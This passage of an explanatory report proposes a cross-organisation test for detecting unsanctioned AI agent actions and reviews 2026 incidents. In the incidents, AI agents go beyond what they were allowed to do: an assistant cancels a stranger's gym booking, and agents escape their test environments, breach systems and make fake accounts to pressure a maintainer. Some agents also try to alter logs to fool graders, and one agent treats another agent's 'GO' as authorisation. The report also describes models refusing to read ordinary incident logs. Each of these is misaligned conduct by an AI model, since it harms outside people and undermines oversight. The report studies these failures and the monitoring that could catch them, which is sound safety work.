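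A test of detection across several organisations would need at least three sets of systems, each with its own logs, clocks and rules on who may read what. The agents would run tasks such as ordering, invoicing and payment, while separate software recorded what happened. Otherwise, errors in the agents' own logs would also corrupt the record used to score detection.

Most of the tasks in a test of a detector would have to be legitimate. To support a claim of fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, the test would need about 30,000 clean runs. These should include innocent runs that look suspicious, such as one in which a supplier really has changed its bank. A few hundred bad runs would probably be enough if they had different causes, including hidden text, misunderstood requests and shortcuts taken by the model. Some attackers should be able to adapt to the detector between attempts.

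The same runs could then go to the detector under different conditions:

| Condition | What the detector can read | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| One company | The employee's company's records only | What the company can catch alone |
| Shared traces | Also the partners' spans, without text | The value of passing on trace identifiers |
| Shared evidence | Also the text and files the partners hold | The value of a contract that gives access to them |
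| Broken traces | Shared evidence, but one gateway drops the identifiers and one log has expired | How much detection depends on perfect records |

The score should count separately whether the detector raised an alert before the money left, whether it found the white line, and whether it identified the right agent and the person responsible for it. A single percentage would not distinguish a detector that stops a false payment from one that explains it well a day later. The employee's company could compare the first and third rows to decide whether access to its partners' records is worth negotiating for.

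## What have real incidents shown?

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, but usually only after something else, such as odd network traffic, alerted them. In one case the agent told its user, and in another nobody noticed for about seven months. Three of the four cases below come from cybersecurity tests that ran without some of the usual safeguards, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how they usually behave.

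### A gym class in Melbourne

Andrew Bird asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to the ABC News report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Bird later asked the assistant to move him up a waiting list. It found that any customer could cancel another's reservation, and removed a stranger from the list.

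Bird found out because the assistant told him. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the assistant wrote that it had tested the flaw on the person in first place and "it actually went through". Bird asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

The main published record is Bird's chat with the assistant. ACS, Australia's professional body for IT workers, reproduces part of it from ABC News. The gym's logs would be better evidence because they could confirm the cancellation independently. The BBC's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) also relies on what Bird said and wrote. Bird has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined a BBC interview, so the case is less certain than the headlines suggest.

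The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless used the report to warn about such shortcuts, which it calls specification gaming. The term fits Bird's account well, because removing someone from a waiting list moves everyone behind them up.

### AISI's cybersecurity test

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a challenge on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data, and ran it 122 times. The agents had internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

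The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The earliest actions had gone unnoticed for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Detection was also partly luck, because the agent used Tor to get around GitHub's network restrictions and might not have triggered the alert without those restrictions.

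AISI had full transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and used them to study why the model had acted as it did (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). For the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the researchers reran the decisive moment in a simulation. They replaced the messages up to the malicious submission with a summary, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue.

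With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the summary also contained a section that said not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So investigators can't reliably find out how a model behaves during a task by asking it what it would do or whether an action is acceptable.

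The written reasoning was also a poor guide. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human developers use such files too. A monitor that reads this reasoning may accept this as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues write that, for this reason, Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident at Anthropic. In the reruns, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model.

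Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the incident independently and found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. The records only partly explain the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but checking this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

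### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved many agents. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck left notes for each other in a shared service for software packages, used that service to reach the internet, and searched for the answers. They got into Hugging Face's systems with login details that its users had accidentally exposed, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

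OpenAI published a technical report in August with a dated list of events. It includes several early signs:

| Date | What people or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the shared notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the notes |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the test and the notes; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
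| 5 July | An alert followed a breakdown of the package service, and staff found an unauthorised account | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in itself, and SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the company credited software that monitors its infrastructure for unusual behaviour. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

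The two companies then matched their records by hand. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. The companies used these details to link their records, as they would use a shared trace ID in a well-run system.

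Hugging Face also had trouble getting an AI model to read its logs. According to Tom's Hardware, it first tried two Anthropic models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A security team that plans to use AI to investigate an attack should test beforehand whether the model will read logs that contain such commands.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the written reasoning of an agent that hesitated because nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then wrote "GO" in the shared notes with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. A delegation chain would have shown that no person had given the second agent any authority to pass on.

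Some agents also tried to erase or alter their message logs, mainly to deceive the software that graded their work. OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs used by its graders and monitors. But the agents reached 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is a good reason to keep a monitor's credentials out of reach of the systems it monitors.

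### Four cases that Anthropic found by searching

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had asked the models to solve cybersecurity tasks and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

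Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth case from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

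The evidence had been in storage all along, but Anthropic at first searched the wrong set of records because it lacked a correct list of which tests could reach the internet.

### Would a trace, a registry or an alert have stopped them?

The answers in this table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Case | Connected trace | Current registry | Divergence alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | Would show the cancellation, but only afterwards | No | Yes, if it held any change to another customer's booking |
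| AISI's test | Would explain the attack, not stop it | No | Probably, if it blocked posts to public websites |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Might have linked the early signs sooner | Might have exposed the accounts that agents made | Yes, but only if staff had stopped the tests |
| Anthropic's four cases | Would explain them, not stop them | Yes, if it included each test's actual network access | Yes, if it blocked any contact with outside systems |

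Tracing would mostly have helped after the incidents, and it would have missed some connections between agents. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. An investigator would have had to search by account name to connect the runs. A trace also wouldn't normally continue through a break-in, because the attacked company has no reason to trust or keep an intruder's identifiers.

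A registry would have helped little with the gym incident or AISI's test, where the people responsible already knew which agent was running. It could have helped OpenAI more. OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts on 26 June, and staff found an unauthorised account on 5 July. Checking accounts against an approved list every day would probably have revealed the two accounts within a day, two weeks before the break-in. By 20 July, responders had 22 such accounts to remove. But many test workloads shared one credential for the package service, so a registry alone would not have shown which agent made a given request.

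Of the three, only alerts could have stopped every case, and simple ones might have been enough. An agent working on a simulated network has no need to open accounts on a public website, and software can detect that activity without reading the agent's reasons. AISI concluded that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. In the gym case, the booking software could have prevented the removal without any AI monitoring by checking whose reservation a customer was trying to cancel.

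OpenAI makes the strongest claim about alerts, stating that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Its monitors of written reasoning did not run on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch a new kind of problem. Staff had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests continued. Another alert would have changed the outcome only if OpenAI had also had a clearer rule about when to stop, which it has since introduced.

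### The incidents nobody reports

Only incidents that somebody noticed can be published, so the known cases were probably easier to notice than the rest. Tor traffic and a broken package service, for example, both attract attention. Searching old transcripts can partly correct for this bias. AISI has searched about 40,000 transcripts from past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But a search covers only text that somebody kept, and it can easily miss a case, as Anthropic's first attempt showed.

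Companies also choose what to publish and when. On 28 July, Hugging Face released what Willison (2026) called an "extremely detailed" technical account. Forlini (2026) complained that OpenAI had by then offered only seven bullet points. OpenAI's full report followed four weeks later and still identifies one affected company only as "Organization 1". An AI company may play down an embarrassing failure, but Engadget points out that stories of powerful agents going too far can also attract investors. An ordinary business whose agent paid the wrong supplier gains nothing from publicity, and such cases may be the most common.

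These incidents can't show how often agents take unsanctioned actions in general either. Mythos 5 did so in about 21% of its runs in AISI's test, but that figure comes from one hard challenge, with internet access on and safeguards off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. A company that uses agents to pay invoices can't apply the 21% figure to its own work. It also can't expect the kind of warning AISI got, because a false payment goes through the same route as a legitimate one.
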